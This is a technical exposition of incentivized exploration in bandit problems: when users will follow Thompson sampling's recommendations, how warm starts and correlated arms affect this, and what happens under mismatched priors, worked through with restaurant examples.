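There is also a formula for any number of visits. The probability that B is best, averaged over the data, gives the same weight to each record as the cases in which B really is better. The diner can therefore reason as if B were truly better, as long as they judge B by the platform's estimate. In those cases B's success rate averages 0.8, so $n$ visits produce $0.8n$ satisfied diners on average. The platform's estimate then averages $(1+0.8n)/(n+2)$, and B's expected lead is

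$$\frac{1+0.8n}{n+2}-0.6=0.2\times\frac{n-1}{n+2}.$$

This is 0.15 after ten visits, and it approaches 0.2 as the platform learns B's quality. A diner who hears "A" never has a reason to refuse, because their expected gain over B is 0.1 before any visits and rises towards 0.3.

Information alone still can't persuade a diner to make the first visit, so the platform has to pay 0.1 for it. *Incentivized Exploration via Filtered Posterior Sampling* (Kalvit, Slivkins and Gur, 2024) also allows a platform to pay for its initial data. After paying for the first visit, the platform can run Thompson sampling without further payments. If it published the ratings instead, it would have to pay 0.27 to send another diner to B after a first bad review.

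The second diner's expected gain is zero, so their choice depends on what indifferent users do. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* notes that the standard results assume indifferent users follow the recommendation. Slivkins, in his later chapter, instead assumes they choose the arm with the higher prior mean. Under that rule, the second diner would go to A whatever they heard, B would still have only one rating, and the third diner would face the same tie. The platform could avoid this by paying for a second visit to B, which would also cost 0.1 if the platform kept the first diner's rating secret.

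### Why the gain rises with data

The gains in the example rise from −0.1 to 0 to 0.05, and the general proof shows that such a rise is no accident. Let $X$ be arm $i$'s estimated lead over arm $j$, and let $Y$ be the probability that arm $i$ is best. One more rating changes them to $X'$ and $Y'$. By Bayes' rule, neither changes on average, so

$$\mathbb{E}[X'Y']=XY+\mathrm{Cov}(X',Y').$$

The expected product can therefore fall only if the new rating tends to move the lead and the probability in opposite directions. With independent arms, there are three possible sources for the rating:

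- **Arm $i$.** A good rating raises both its lead and its chance of being best, and a bad rating lowers both.
- **Arm $j$.** A good rating lowers both, and a bad rating raises both.
- **Any other arm.** The rating changes arm $i$'s chance of being best but not its lead over arm $j$, so the covariance is zero.

This reasoning uses the FKG inequality, named after Fortuin, Kasteleyn and Ginibre. It implies that two quantities can't be negatively correlated if they depend on independent inputs and raising any one input never moves them in opposite directions. Here the inputs are the qualities of the arms. The argument requires these qualities to be independent and a higher reward to be stronger evidence that an arm is good, as it is with Bernoulli rewards.

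The product rises on average from every possible history, including discouraging ones. After one satisfied diner at B, the product is 0.043, and another visit would raise it to 0.067 on average. After one dissatisfied diner, it is −0.043, and another visit would raise it to −0.027 on average. The product is therefore a submartingale, a random sequence whose expected next value is never below its present value.

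The rest of the proof is an induction over users. If everyone before round $t$ has complied, the platform has the data that Thompson sampling would have collected. The expected product is then at least as high as it was a round earlier, so user $t$ complies too. In the example, the second diner has a 0.4 chance of adding to B's record. The third diner's expected gain from following "B" is therefore about 0.022, and from then on compliance doesn't depend on a tie.

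An occasional refusal wouldn't undo this. Kalvit and colleagues point out that their guarantee for Thompson sampling depends only on the initial data, so it holds whatever later users do. A diner therefore doesn't have to trust that earlier diners followed their recommendations.

### Equal prior means

The submartingale implies that if every arm has the same prior mean, Thompson sampling is BIC from the first round, with no initial data. Every estimated lead then starts at zero, and so does the product. Since the product never falls on average, its expected value stays at or above zero.

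Suppose two restaurants open on the same day, both with uniform priors. The first diner is indifferent and follows the recommendation, say to restaurant 1. If that diner is satisfied, restaurant 2 trails by 0.167 and has a one-third chance of being better. If not, restaurant 2 leads by 0.167 and has a two-thirds chance. The average product for restaurant 2 is

$$\tfrac12\left(-0.167\times\tfrac13\right)+\tfrac12\left(0.167\times\tfrac23\right)=0.028.$$

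Dividing by the 0.5 chance of hearing "restaurant 2" gives an expected gain of 0.056. By symmetry, a second diner who hears "restaurant 1" expects the same gain.

The priors need only have equal means. The theorem holds even if diners know nothing about one restaurant and are nearly certain that the other satisfies half of its customers. However, the means must be exactly equal. If one is even slightly lower, the product for that arm starts below zero, and the first user who is recommended that arm will refuse.

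### The warm start

For unequal prior means, Sellke and Slivkins give the platform a warm start of $N$ samples of each arm. Their theorem uses two features of the prior:

- $e$ is the smallest value, over all pairs of arms, of $\mathbb{E}[\max(\mu_i-\mu_j,\,0)]$. This is arm $i$'s average lead over arm $j$, where cases in which it trails count as zero.
- $d$ is the smallest prior probability that any given arm is the best.

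Thompson sampling is BIC after the warm start if

$$N\ge C\,e^{-2}\log(1/d),$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the prior, the number of arms or the number of users.

In the restaurant example, B is better with probability 0.4 and then leads by 0.2 on average, which contributes 0.08. A is better with probability 0.6 and then leads by 0.3, which contributes 0.18. Therefore $e$ = 0.08 and $d$ = 0.4, and the theorem asks for

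$$C\times\frac{\ln 2.5}{0.08^2}\approx 143\,C$$

samples of each restaurant. Even if $C$ were 1, this would be 143 times the single visit to B that the exact calculation requires. The theorem also asks for 143 samples of A, whose quality everyone already knows.

The gap is even clearer when the priors are equal. For ten restaurants with uniform priors, $e$ is 1/6 and $d$ is 1/10, so the formula gives about $83\,C$ samples of each, although the theorem for equal means shows that none are needed. *Incentivizing Combinatorial Bandit Exploration* (2022) describes the initial data that Thompson sampling needs as "small (in theory)". That is fair if "small" means that the number doesn't grow with the number of users, but the formula isn't a good estimate of how many ratings a platform should collect.

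### Where the formula comes from

With unlimited data, the platform would recommend arm $i$ exactly when that arm was best, and no user would have reason to object. The warm start has to bring the platform's estimates close enough to the truth that users still have no reason to object. Sellke and Slivkins measure the remaining error with what they call a Bayesian Chernoff bound.

By the ordinary Chernoff bound, the average of $N$ ratings between 0 and 1 differs from the true mean by at least $x$ with probability at most $2e^{-2Nx^2}$. The Bayesian version bounds the distance between a posterior draw and the true mean. It uses the same symmetry as probability matching, which is that the draw and the true mean have the same distribution given the data. The draw is therefore as likely as the true mean to be far from the average rating. If both are within $x$ of that average, they are within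 $2x$ of each other. After 400 ratings, a posterior draw is within 0.2 of the true mean except with probability of about 0.001. A similar bound holds for the posterior mean.

This bound doesn't depend on the prior's shape, so the result covers priors that are lopsided or have several peaks. But the probability is an average over the prior, so the posterior can still be far off after 400 ratings if the true mean was extremely unlikely under the prior.

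The theorem includes a logarithm because the platform's estimates might be at their worst in exactly the cases where arm $i$ is best. If arm $i$ is best with probability $d$, the relevant bound is the average error in the worst share $d$ of all cases, which is of order $\sqrt{\log(1/d)/N}$. Keeping that below $e$ requires $N$ to be of order $e^{-2}\log(1/d)$.

The theorem also uses $e$ in place of arm $i$'s average lead in the cases where arm $i$ is best. By the FKG inequality, that lead is at least $e$, but it can be much larger. For B, the lead is 0.2 and $e$ is 0.08. Since the formula squares this number, the substitution alone makes the requirement more than six times as large.

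### Why the switching time is fixed

The platform must start Thompson sampling at a time fixed in advance from the prior, and it must be certain to have all the samples by then. It cannot switch earlier whenever the data come in quickly, because if the switching time depends on the results, the switch reveals something about them.

Suppose the platform pays diners to visit B until one is dissatisfied, and only then starts Thompson sampling. If the first diner is satisfied, the platform offers the second diner money to go to B. A second diner who is recommended B without an offer of money can therefore infer that the first was dissatisfied. B's estimated mean is then one-third, so the second diner goes to A. If the platform instead always switched to Thompson sampling after one visit, it could recommend B to the second diner whether or not the first was satisfied, and it would do so four times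 as often after a satisfied diner as after a dissatisfied one.

The problem remains when the platform uses no money, even though users then can't see which phase they are in. Users may be willing to follow the initial algorithm in round 50 only because they average over all the histories that could have led there. If the platform ends the initial algorithm early in histories where the data are already complete, that average changes for users in the remaining histories.

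### Collecting the first samples with information

A platform that doesn't want to pay for the warm start needs a BIC algorithm for it. Sellke and Slivkins designed one called ExponentialExploration. It adds the arms one at a time, starting with those that have the highest prior means, and explores each new arm in blocks long enough to collect all $N$ samples at once. The probability of exploring a new arm starts tiny and grows exponentially.

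The example of B and its ten rivals, each either good or bad, shows why such growth is possible. In the scheme with groups, the platform could send only one diner in 513 to B as an experiment, and that rate stays the same for as long as it experiments.

A platform can do better by using what the experiments reveal. Suppose, for simplicity, that one visit reveals B's quality, and let $p$ be the probability that the platform has already made that visit. If it has, it recommends B whenever B is better than every rival. B's success rate is above 0.9 with probability 0.1, and it then averages 0.95, which is 0.35 more than a diner expects from any particular rival. These recommendations contribute an expected gain of at least

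$$p\times0.1\times0.35=0.035\,p.$$

A diner sent to B before it has been explored loses 0.1, so this gain can offset new exploration with an additional probability of $0.35p$. The probability of having explored B therefore grows by 35% with every diner. Starting from 1 in 513, it reaches certainty in 21 steps. With twenty rivals, it starts a thousand times lower, below 1 in 500,000, and reaches certainty in 44 steps. The starting probability shrinks exponentially as arms are added, but the number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of arms. *Geometry Meets Incentives* (2025) attributes the initial stage's sample efficiency to this carefully tuned exploration.

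### How many rounds the warm start takes

Sellke and Slivkins prove upper and lower bounds on the number of rounds needed to collect the initial samples. They describe the typical result as polynomial in the number of arms and exponential in the "strength of beliefs". Beliefs are strong when users are nearly certain about each arm's quality before the platform has any data.

A simple argument for two restaurants shows why strong beliefs are so costly. Suppose the platform has to be certain that someone has tried B by round $T$, and that B's prior mean is 0.1 below A's. Whoever visits B first loses 0.1 in expectation. The recommendations of B in other rounds have to make up for this loss, since otherwise diners would refuse in at least one round. In any single round, the gain from recommending B can't exceed

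$$g=\mathbb{E}[\max(\mu_B-\mu_A,\,0)],$$

which is what the platform could offer if it knew both qualities exactly. It follows that $T$ must be at least $1+0.1/g$.

Now suppose diners' beliefs about A follow a Beta(60,40) distribution and their beliefs about B follow Beta(50,50), each with the weight of about a hundred ratings. The platform then needs more than 40 rounds. Doubling the weight of each belief raises the minimum to about 250, and doubling it again raises it to more than 4,000. The prior means stay at 0.6 and 0.5, but the minimum rises because diners are surer of them, which makes it less plausible that the platform has found B to be better.

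The exponential growth occurs only when diners have strong beliefs about both restaurants. If they know a great deal about A but almost nothing about B, B might be far better, and a platform that has explored B can offer a substantial gain. ExponentialExploration can use that gain to quickly increase the probability of exploration, even from a tiny starting value. A platform that adds new options to familiar ones is therefore in a better position than one whose users have firm opinions about every option.

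### The price of incentives

Sellke and Slivkins define the price of incentives as the performance lost to make an algorithm BIC. After the warm start, the platform runs ordinary Thompson sampling, so making the algorithm BIC causes no further loss. If the warm start takes $T_0$ rounds, total Bayesian regret is at most $T_0$ plus the usual bound for Thompson sampling, because regret is at most 1 per round.

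Mansour and colleagues' reduction, which uses groups of $L$ users, instead multiplies the regret bound by $\sqrt L$. In the case where A was almost certainly good, the groups had 198 diners, so the factor is about 14. If ordinary Thompson sampling would lose 500 satisfied diners out of a million, the reduction's bound would be about 7,000 plus the regret from its own initial samples, while the two-stage method's bound would be 500 plus $T_0$.

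An additive loss can still be large. Mansour and colleagues' elimination algorithm also had an additive loss, and Sellke and Slivkins improved on it by making the loss typically grow polynomially, rather than exponentially, with the number of arms. With strong enough beliefs, $T_0$ could still exceed the number of users the platform will ever have, which would make the guarantee for the second stage irrelevant.

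In the example where A's quality is known, the platform pays one diner 0.1, and every later diner follows Thompson sampling as if they had no choice.

### Other standard algorithms

Sellke and Slivkins left open whether other standard bandit algorithms become BIC after a warm start. Kalvit and colleagues later proved that UCB and a greedy rule that compares average past rewards both do. Their proof requires many more samples and an extra condition on the prior that limits how likely two arms are to be almost equally good.

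In the restaurant example, with the unspecified constants set to 1, their formula for Thompson sampling requires about 40 samples of each arm. This is lower than the earlier figure of 143 because they measure an arm's average lead only in the cases where that arm is best. The greedy rule would need about 6,000 samples. UCB, with a standard bonus and 10,000 users, would need about 17,500, so the users would run out before the warm start ended.

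These numbers are sufficient, but the true requirements may be much lower. One visit to B is enough for the greedy rule in this example. From then on, diners hear "B" only if more than 60% of its visitors were satisfied, and in every such case B's posterior mean is at least 0.6. However, the greedy rule may permanently stop recommending B after one bad review, even if B is better.

UCB's bonus can make its recommendations uninformative. In round 1,000, a standard bonus for an arm with $n$ visits is $\sqrt{2\ln 1000/n}$, which exceeds 0.6 as long as $n$ is 38 or less. If A's index is its known mean of 0.6, UCB recommends B at any of these visit counts, even if every visitor was dissatisfied. A diner who hears "B" therefore learns nothing from the recommendation and still expects to lose 0.1 by following it. Thompson sampling recommends B less often after bad reviews, so its recommendation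 is some evidence that B is good from the first visit onwards.

The same paper strengthens the guarantee for Thompson sampling in two ways. With enough initial data, users strictly prefer the recommended arm, by at least half of the average lead in the formula, so it no longer matters how they break ties. With $K$ arms and uniform priors, a warm start of order $K^3\log K$ samples of each arm also lets the platform send a complete ranking instead of naming only one arm. This partly addresses the objection that people dislike bare advice, though the ranking comes from a random draw rather than the platform's best estimate.

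### Users who don't know their place in line

*Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, 2026) covers a much wider range of algorithms by changing what users are assumed to know. Its argument starts from the similarity between incentives and regret. The BIC condition requires each recommendation to be at least as good as any alternative in every round. A bound on swap regret, which measures how much the algorithm could have gained by replacing every recommendation of one arm with another, requires almost the same thing on average over rounds. The average is what matters to a user who does not know their place in the sequence.

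Suppose an algorithm loses 100 satisfied diners out of 10,000, or 0.01 per diner, and recommends B about 40% of the time. A diner who thinks they are equally likely to be anywhere in the line of 10,000 could gain at most 0.01/0.4 = 0.025 by going to A whenever they are told B. Following the advice is therefore an approximate equilibrium, meaning that if everyone else complies, no diner can gain more than a small amount by deviating.

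Users may know their position roughly, but Ramalingam and colleagues require their uncertainty to cover somewhat more than $\sqrt T$ places. In their example, a customer knows she is roughly the 113,000th, give or take about 500 places. The platform doesn't need to know anyone's prior, and users may disagree with one another and may believe that quality changes slowly over time. However, each user must believe that every arm has a reasonable chance of being the best by some margin.

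This uncertainty can remove the need to pay someone to visit B first. The first diner refuses Thompson sampling's advice because they know that nobody has tried B. A diner who might equally well be the 5,000th expects the advice to rest on many earlier visits, in which case following a recommendation of B is worth almost 0.2 more than choosing A. The possibility of being first hardly affects the average gain from following the advice. The result is weaker than Sellke and Slivkins's in one respect, since it guarantees only that users gain little by disobeying. It also depends on users not finding out how many people came before them, which a page showing a restaurant's number of reviews would reveal.

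## Extending the proof to options with related qualities

Sellke and Slivkins assume that a visit to one restaurant reveals nothing about another. Real restaurants share cooks, suppliers and styles of food, so a good meal at one can suggest that others are good too. Their proof uses independence in two places. First, it ensures that a new rating never lowers, on average, the product of an arm's estimated lead and its chance of being best. Second, it gives a minimum for an arm's average lead when that arm is best, and this minimum determines the size of the warm start. The first step can fail when arms are related, but several alternatives can replace the second.

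### A good review that helps a rival more

Mark Sellke's *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions* gives a counterexample with three arms, which we can picture as restaurants. Let $x$ be how much the city's diners like spicy food and $y$ how much they like live music. Both are unknown, with independent Gaussian priors of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. We measure satisfaction relative to an average meal, so it can be negative.

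| Restaurant | Mean satisfaction | Prior chance of being best |
|---|---|---|
| 1: spicy food | $x$ | 0.10 |
| 2: mild food | $-x$ | 0.47 |
| 3: very spicy food and live music | $1.8x + 0.6y$ | 0.43 |

All three prior means are zero, so Thompson sampling would be BIC from the first round if the arms were independent. For simplicity, suppose that one visit reveals a restaurant's mean exactly. If the first diner goes to restaurant 1 or 2, the platform learns $x$ and nothing about $y$. It can then recommend restaurant 1 only if $x$ is positive, since otherwise restaurant 2 is better. But restaurant 3 then has an estimated mean of $1.8x$, which is $0.8x$ higher than restaurant 1's.

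A first visit to restaurant 3 doesn't make up for this, because restaurant 1 is then as likely to be best after a good result as after an equally bad one. In that case, a recommendation of restaurant 1 gives no evidence about how it compares with restaurant 3. Averaging over the first diner's possible visits, a second diner who hears "restaurant 1" expects restaurant 3 to be better by about 0.18 and refuses the recommendation.

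Good news about restaurant 1 raises its chance of being best by ruling out restaurant 2, but it also lowers restaurant 1's lead over restaurant 3. With independent arms, no single rating can have both effects.

More data solves the problem. Once diners have visited restaurant 3 and one of the others, the platform knows both $x$ and $y$. It then recommends restaurant 1 only when that restaurant is best, and a diner who gets this recommendation expects to gain 0.39 over restaurant 3. Diners can therefore have reason to ignore a recommendation after one visit but follow it later, so a proof for related arms can't proceed one rating at a time from the prior and has to rely on the warm start.

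### What the warm start needs

The warm-start proof requires a positive lower bound on arm $i$'s average lead over arm $j$ when arm $i$ is best, so that the lead outweighs the platform's estimation error. Sellke and Slivkins use the independence of the arms' qualities to show that this lead is at least $e$, the smallest average lead of any arm over another, counting the lead as zero when the first arm trails.

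With two arms, this is true even without independence. Arm $i$ is best exactly when it leads arm $j$, so considering only those cases can only raise its average lead. *Incentivizing Combinatorial Bandit Exploration*, by Hu, Ngo, Slivkins and Wu, therefore extends the guarantee to two arms with any joint prior.

For more arms, Kalvit and colleagues avoid the need for independence by using the average lead in those cases directly. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be its smallest value over all pairs of arms, and $\delta_0$ the smallest chance that any arm has of being best. If both are positive, a warm start of

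$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon_0^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta_0}$$

samples of each arm is enough, however the arms are related.

This works well for a short list of arms, but a navigation service may have millions of routes over a few hundred roads and can't sample every route. The next two models let it learn about shared components instead.

The approximate guarantee that Ramalingam and colleagues prove for users who are unsure of their place in line doesn't require independent arms either.

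### Menus made of independent dishes

Hu, Ngo and colleagues study combinatorial semi-bandits, where each arm is a set of basic items called atoms, chosen from $d$ in total. An arm's reward is the sum of its atoms' rewards, and the platform observes each atom's reward separately. Their examples include outfits made of several items of clothing and driving routes. A set menu also fits if diners rate every dish. The dishes' qualities are independent, but a menu of soup and fish is related to a menu of soup and lamb because both include the soup.

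The original argument still works if we treat the dishes, rather than the menus, as the independent inputs. A better soup adds the same amount to both menus, so it doesn't change the fish menu's lead over the lamb menu. Better fish raises that lead and the fish menu's chance of being the best menu of all, while better lamb lowers both. A better dish that is on neither menu lowers that chance but doesn't change the lead. Since no dish moves the two quantities in opposite directions, the correlation inequality applies.

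When each dish is rated good or bad, the same reasoning applies to each new set of ratings. The reversal in the spice example therefore can't happen here, and menus with equal prior means need no warm start.

For the general case, Hu, Ngo and colleagues require

$$C\,d^2e^{-2}\log(1/\delta)$$

ratings of each dish, where $e$ is now the smallest average lead between menus and $\delta$ the smallest chance that any menu is best. The factor $d^2$ is there because a menu's estimate combines the errors for all its dishes. Kalvit and colleagues replace $d$ with the largest number of dishes on any menu. For two-dish menus from six dishes with uniform priors, and with constants set to 1, the first formula gives about 3,500 ratings per dish. Theirs gives 74, partly because it also uses $\varepsilon_0$. Neither is a good estimate of the true requirement, since these menus have equal prior means.

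The formulas are more useful for showing how the requirement grows. Twenty dishes make 184,756 ten-dish menus, but the small chance that any particular menu is best affects the requirement only logarithmically. For Beta priors from a fixed list, under mild conditions, the number of ratings per dish is of order $d^3\log d$.

Collecting those ratings without payments is harder. The first method in Hu, Ngo and colleagues waits for a run of bad ratings that makes every familiar dish look worse than the untried ones. If ten dishes have uniform priors, the chance that every dish's first three ratings are bad is $(1/4)^{10}$, or about one in a million. The bound on the number of rounds is exponential in $d$ for Beta priors and menus of equal size, and exponential in $d^2$ for arbitrary menus. A second method allows other priors for certain families of menus, with a bound exponential in $d^3$.

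Sellke starts from the same kind of rare event but uses the growth strategy of ExponentialExploration. The growth rate depends on a game in which the platform knows the dishes' true qualities and may recommend a menu containing the new dish. The user replies with a menu without that dish. Let $\lambda$ be the average advantage over the user's menu that the platform can guarantee for its own, whatever the user's strategy. The number of rounds is then polynomial in $d$ and in the number of ratings required, divided by $\lambda$.

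Sellke also proves a lower bound, using an easier version of the game in which the platform knows the quality of all the other dishes. The two bounds can differ because the order in which the platform introduces dishes affects what it knows. Dishes that appear together on menus have no natural order, unlike single arms, which can be ordered from the highest prior mean to the lowest.

### Restaurants with shared features

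In a linear bandit, each arm has $d$ known features, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The spice example is a linear bandit with two features. Each diner gives one rating for the whole evening, so the platform doesn't see separate ratings for the spice and the music.

Sellke replaces independence with a condition on the shape of the prior. The weights are uniformly distributed over a convex set (one without dents or holes) that contains a ball of radius $r$ around zero and lies inside the ball of radius 1. Arms have length 1 and are at least $\varepsilon$ apart. The result also covers Gaussian priors centred on zero if their spread is neither too small nor too large in any direction.

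Convexity helps because it limits how small arm $i$'s average lead can be when arm $i$ is best. Each comparison with a rival cuts the set of possible weights along a flat boundary, so the region where arm $i$ is best is convex. Arms $i$ and $j$ tie on the boundary between them, and arm $i$'s lead over arm $j$ grows with distance from it. A reasonably wide convex region can't have almost all its volume next to one face. The average distance from the base is a third of the height for a triangle and $1/(d+1)$ of the height for a $d$-dimensional pyramid. Sellke's minimum for the average lead similarly shrinks only in proportion to $1/d$.

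The chance that a particular arm is best may be as small as $(r\varepsilon/4)^d$, but its logarithm adds only another factor of $d$. Thompson sampling is BIC in round $t$ if the earlier data satisfy

$$\gamma \ge \frac{C d^4\log(t)\log(4/r\varepsilon)}{r^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how well the data cover the least explored direction. In every direction, the squared components of the past arms must sum to at least $\gamma$. If every feature had its own arm, this would mean at least $\gamma$ visits to each arm, so a platform that buys its data typically needs about $\gamma d$ visits.

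The $\log t$ factor arises because earlier choices may depend on earlier results. Kalvit and colleagues remove this factor and lower $d^4$ to $d^3$ for a warm start whose schedule is fixed in advance.

The platform doesn't have to sample the arms it will later recommend, as long as its data cover every direction in the feature space. If a restaurant opens after the warm start, the platform can estimate its quality from its features and the existing data. The restaurant can therefore join the list without a warm start of its own, provided it isn't too similar to another arm.

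### When one direction is almost impossible to explore

A modest warm start can still take a very long time to collect. In another of Sellke's examples, with $d=100$, each ordinary restaurant combines 99 features, and two special restaurants have only the hundredth. Diners expect each ordinary feature to be slightly good on average. The highest prior mean among the ordinary restaurants is about 0.124. That restaurant's standard deviation is only about 0.022, because its quality depends on 99 independent weights whose surprises mostly cancel out. Neither special restaurant can have a mean above 0.01.

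Information can make a special restaurant attractive only if the favourite is more than five standard deviations worse than expected. By the same calculation as for two restaurants with strong beliefs, the platform needs hundreds of millions of diners before it can be certain that one of them has tried a special restaurant. In general, the number of diners needed grows exponentially with $d$.

*Geometry Meets Incentives* (2025), by Schiffer and Sellke, shows that this barrier disappears when the arms form the whole unit ball, meaning the platform can recommend any mixture of features whose vector has length at most 1. The best arm points in the direction of the estimated weights, so even weak evidence about a new feature changes it slightly. With a fixed list of options, such as restaurants, the same evidence would usually leave the favourite unchanged.

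The algorithm uses this flexibility to explore one new direction at a time:

1. It tosses a coin whose odds depend on its data. The odds are such that, given heads, the expected weight in every explored direction is exactly zero. The best arm for a user who knows only that the coin landed heads therefore lies in the unexplored directions.
2. It turns the result into a weak signal. After heads, the signal is whether the reward was positive. After tails, it is the sign of a random number. The best arm given this signal tilts very slightly towards a new direction.
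3. It recommends the tilted arm many times and uses the average reward as a stronger signal. The next arm tilts at least twice as far, and the process repeats until the tilt is large enough.

Heads may be exponentially rare, but a tilt grows quickly when it doubles repeatedly, becoming about a million times larger after twenty doublings. The number of rounds therefore grows only polynomially with $d$ under Schiffer and Sellke's conditions. These require that the weights have some chance of being clearly positive in every direction, vary enough in every direction, and rarely take extreme values.

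The result doesn't combine perfectly with Thompson sampling, because Sellke's theorem applies only to arms that are some distance apart, and a ball contains arms that are arbitrarily close together. The combined algorithm therefore guarantees only that a user loses at most a small amount by complying, and making that amount smaller requires more initial data. Schiffer and Sellke expect their method to work for other smooth sets of arms, but they prove it only for the ball.

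### Filtering the posterior draw

After each posterior draw, Thompson sampling shows the user only which arm would be best if the draw were true. Kalvit and colleagues treat this step as a filter that the platform can change. In filtered posterior sampling, the platform draws a complete model $u_t$ from the posterior, and a fixed, publicly known rule $Q$ turns the draw into a message. If $Q$ reports the best arm, the algorithm is ordinary Thompson sampling. $Q$ could instead report a ranking, a range containing the model or, if the set of possible models is finite, the whole draw.

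The matching identity carries over from arms to messages. If $u^*$ is the true model, then for every message $m$,

$$\Pr[Q(u_t)=m\mid\text{data}]=\Pr[Q(u^*)=m\mid\text{data}].$$

After a sufficient warm start, a user can therefore treat a message about the draw almost as if it were about the true model. The proof requires that every message have positive prior probability and that the arm it recommends have a positive average lead when the message is true of $u^*$. The arms can be related in any way that satisfies these conditions.

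Richer messages are useful when the platform doesn't know what a user wants or can choose. Suppose some diners are vegetarian and one restaurant serves only meat. If the platform named only that restaurant, a vegetarian would learn little about the others. With a ranking, each diner can go to the highest-ranked restaurant that suits them, and the platform doesn't need to ask about their diet. For three restaurants with uniform priors, every ranking has probability 1/6, and restaurants next to each other in the ranking differ by 0.25 on average. The formula then gives about $40\,C$ visits to each.

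Such a simple message works only for some kinds of private preference. Suppose restaurants differ only in spiciness, and the platform knows that diners in general clearly like or clearly dislike spice. Then "choose the spiciest" or "choose the mildest" works for every diner, whichever restaurants are nearby. If diners might be almost indifferent to spice, the same message can still point them to the better restaurant, but the expected gain may be too small to outweigh the platform's errors.

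As a fallback, the platform can divide the possible models into small regions and report which region contains the draw. Users then lose at most a small amount by following the message. Reducing this loss requires smaller regions and more initial data.

### Users who misreport who they are

A platform could also ask users about themselves, but Thompson sampling gives some of them a reason to lie. *Truthful Mechanisms for Linear Bandit Games with Private Contexts* (Hu and Duan, 2025) considers patients who report their medical history before a trial assigns them a treatment. Patients can see the earlier data and the assignment rule, but they can influence their treatment only through what they report.

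Suppose there are two types of patient, and treatment 1 currently looks better for both. The evidence is stronger for the first type, so Thompson sampling gives treatment 1 to them with probability 0.95 and to the second type with probability 0.7. If the second type's estimated success rates are 0.7 with treatment 1 and 0.5 with treatment 2, an honest patient of that type has an expected 0.64 chance of success. By claiming to be the first type, the patient can raise this to 0.69 and leave more of the exploration to others. Hu and Duan prove that such lies can make regret grow in proportion to $T$ in the worst case.

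Their remedy adjusts the probabilities in every round with a linear program, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. It keeps each type's probabilities as close as possible to those of Thompson sampling. The main constraints are that no type can gain by pretending to be another and that each treatment's average probability across all types stays the same.

In the example, both types want treatment 1, so if one type were more likely to receive it, the other would have a reason to lie. Both must therefore receive it with probability 0.825. The second type's expected success rate rises to 0.665, while the first type takes on some of the exploration. Thompson sampling's matched probabilities now hold only on average across the patients.

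Keeping that average lets Hu and Duan reuse the usual approach of counting how often Thompson sampling picks an inferior arm. They prove regret of order $\ln T$ for two types with Gaussian priors and noise. For more types, they rely on simulations. Regret still grew more slowly than $T$ in these simulations, but it increased faster with the number of types than under Thompson sampling with honest patients. Their method needs no warm start because the honesty constraint applies directly to the current estimates, but it doesn't give patients a reason to accept the assigned treatment.

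Li, Cheng and Dai (2026), in *Incentivized Exploration with Stochastic Covariates*, return to users who can refuse, but assume that the platform observes their features. They describe earlier work as limited to fixed features, although Kalvit and colleagues' model already lets a different type of user arrive in each round. The larger change is that, after a warm start, they replace posterior sampling with a rule based on estimated gaps. With $K$ products, one that trails the leader by an estimated gap $g$ has probability

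$$\frac{1}{K+\gamma g},$$

where $\gamma$ now stands for a parameter that rises as the platform's predictions improve. With three products, a gap of 0.1 and $\gamma=100$, this probability is 1/13. By the platform's estimates, each trailing product adds less than $1/\gamma$ to the expected loss in a round. That makes the loss easy to control without the matching identity, and Li and colleagues prove regret of order $\sqrt{KdT}$, up to logarithmic factors, for users who tolerate a small expected loss. Their prior still treats the products as independent of one another.

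## When the prior or the reward model is wrong

The proofs that users will follow Thompson sampling assume that the reward model, which gives the probability of each rating for a given mean, fits the ratings, that the platform's prior describes the arms correctly, and that users share that prior. Regret depends on the first two assumptions, because a platform that misreads its data or starts from bad beliefs can keep choosing the wrong arm. Users' beliefs don't affect regret as long as users follow the platform's recommendations.

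Whether users follow a recommendation depends on the third assumption. They decide by their own beliefs, so they may follow a recommendation based on a false prior that they share, or refuse one based on a true prior that they don't.

### Users with a different prior

In the restaurant example, everyone knows that A satisfies 60% of diners, and the platform gives B a uniform prior. After B has had one visit, a diner who shares that prior and is recommended B is exactly indifferent between the two restaurants. Suppose instead that diners' prior for B is Beta(1,2), whose mean is one-third, perhaps because new restaurants in their city are usually poor.

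| First visitor to B | Probability, by diners' beliefs | Platform's chance of recommending B next | Diners' estimate of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 1/3 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Dissatisfied | 2/3 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The next diner to hear "B" expects a satisfaction rate of

$$\frac{\tfrac13(0.64)(0.50)+\tfrac23(0.16)(0.25)}{\tfrac13(0.64)+\tfrac23(0.16)}\approx 0.42.$$

This is below A's 0.6, so the diner refuses. The diner would refuse even if they knew for certain that the first visitor was satisfied, because their estimate of B would be only 0.5.

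These diners can eventually be persuaded with more data. Their expected satisfaction on hearing "B" is 0.47 after two visits, 0.59 after seven and just over 0.60 after eight. If the platform had also used Beta(1,2), six visits would have been enough, so only two of the extra visits come from the mismatch and the rest come from the diners' pessimism. But a platform that wrongly assumed diners shared its uniform prior would start after one visit.

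Optimistic diners cause the opposite problem. If their prior is Beta(2,1), they expect B to satisfy two-thirds of its visitors. After one visit, a diner who is told to go to A still expects B to satisfy 61.5% of its visitors, and goes to B instead. After two visits, diners follow the recommendation whether it is A or B.

Agrawal and Goyal's regret bound holds even if the uniform prior is inaccurate, but it assumes that users follow the platform's recommendations. If B satisfies 80% of diners but everyone who is recommended B goes to A instead, B's record never grows past one visit. The platform then loses an average of 0.2 satisfied diners per round for as long as it runs.

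### Why Thompson sampling needs a reward model

Bayes' rule updates a belief using the probability of the observed rating under each possible mean. This probability is the mean for a satisfied diner and one minus the mean for a dissatisfied diner, which leads to the Beta update.

If a diner instead gives B a rating of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the mean alone doesn't determine how likely that rating was. A restaurant with a mean of 0.7 might get 0.7 from every diner, which would make the rating certain, or 1 from 70% of diners and 0 from the rest, which would make it impossible. So the platform has to assume a family of reward distributions before it can calculate a posterior.

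UCB and epsilon-greedy use average ratings and never calculate how likely a rating was. They need only a bound on the noise, like the $\sigma$ that Feng and colleagues use in UCB's bonus.

Designers often choose a reward model because it is easy to update. *Ballad* (2026) uses Thompson sampling to divide the work of discovering heuristics among language models. It treats rewards as Gaussian with unknown mean and variance but clips them at zero, so they cannot be exactly Gaussian. The paper calls the model a working approximation.

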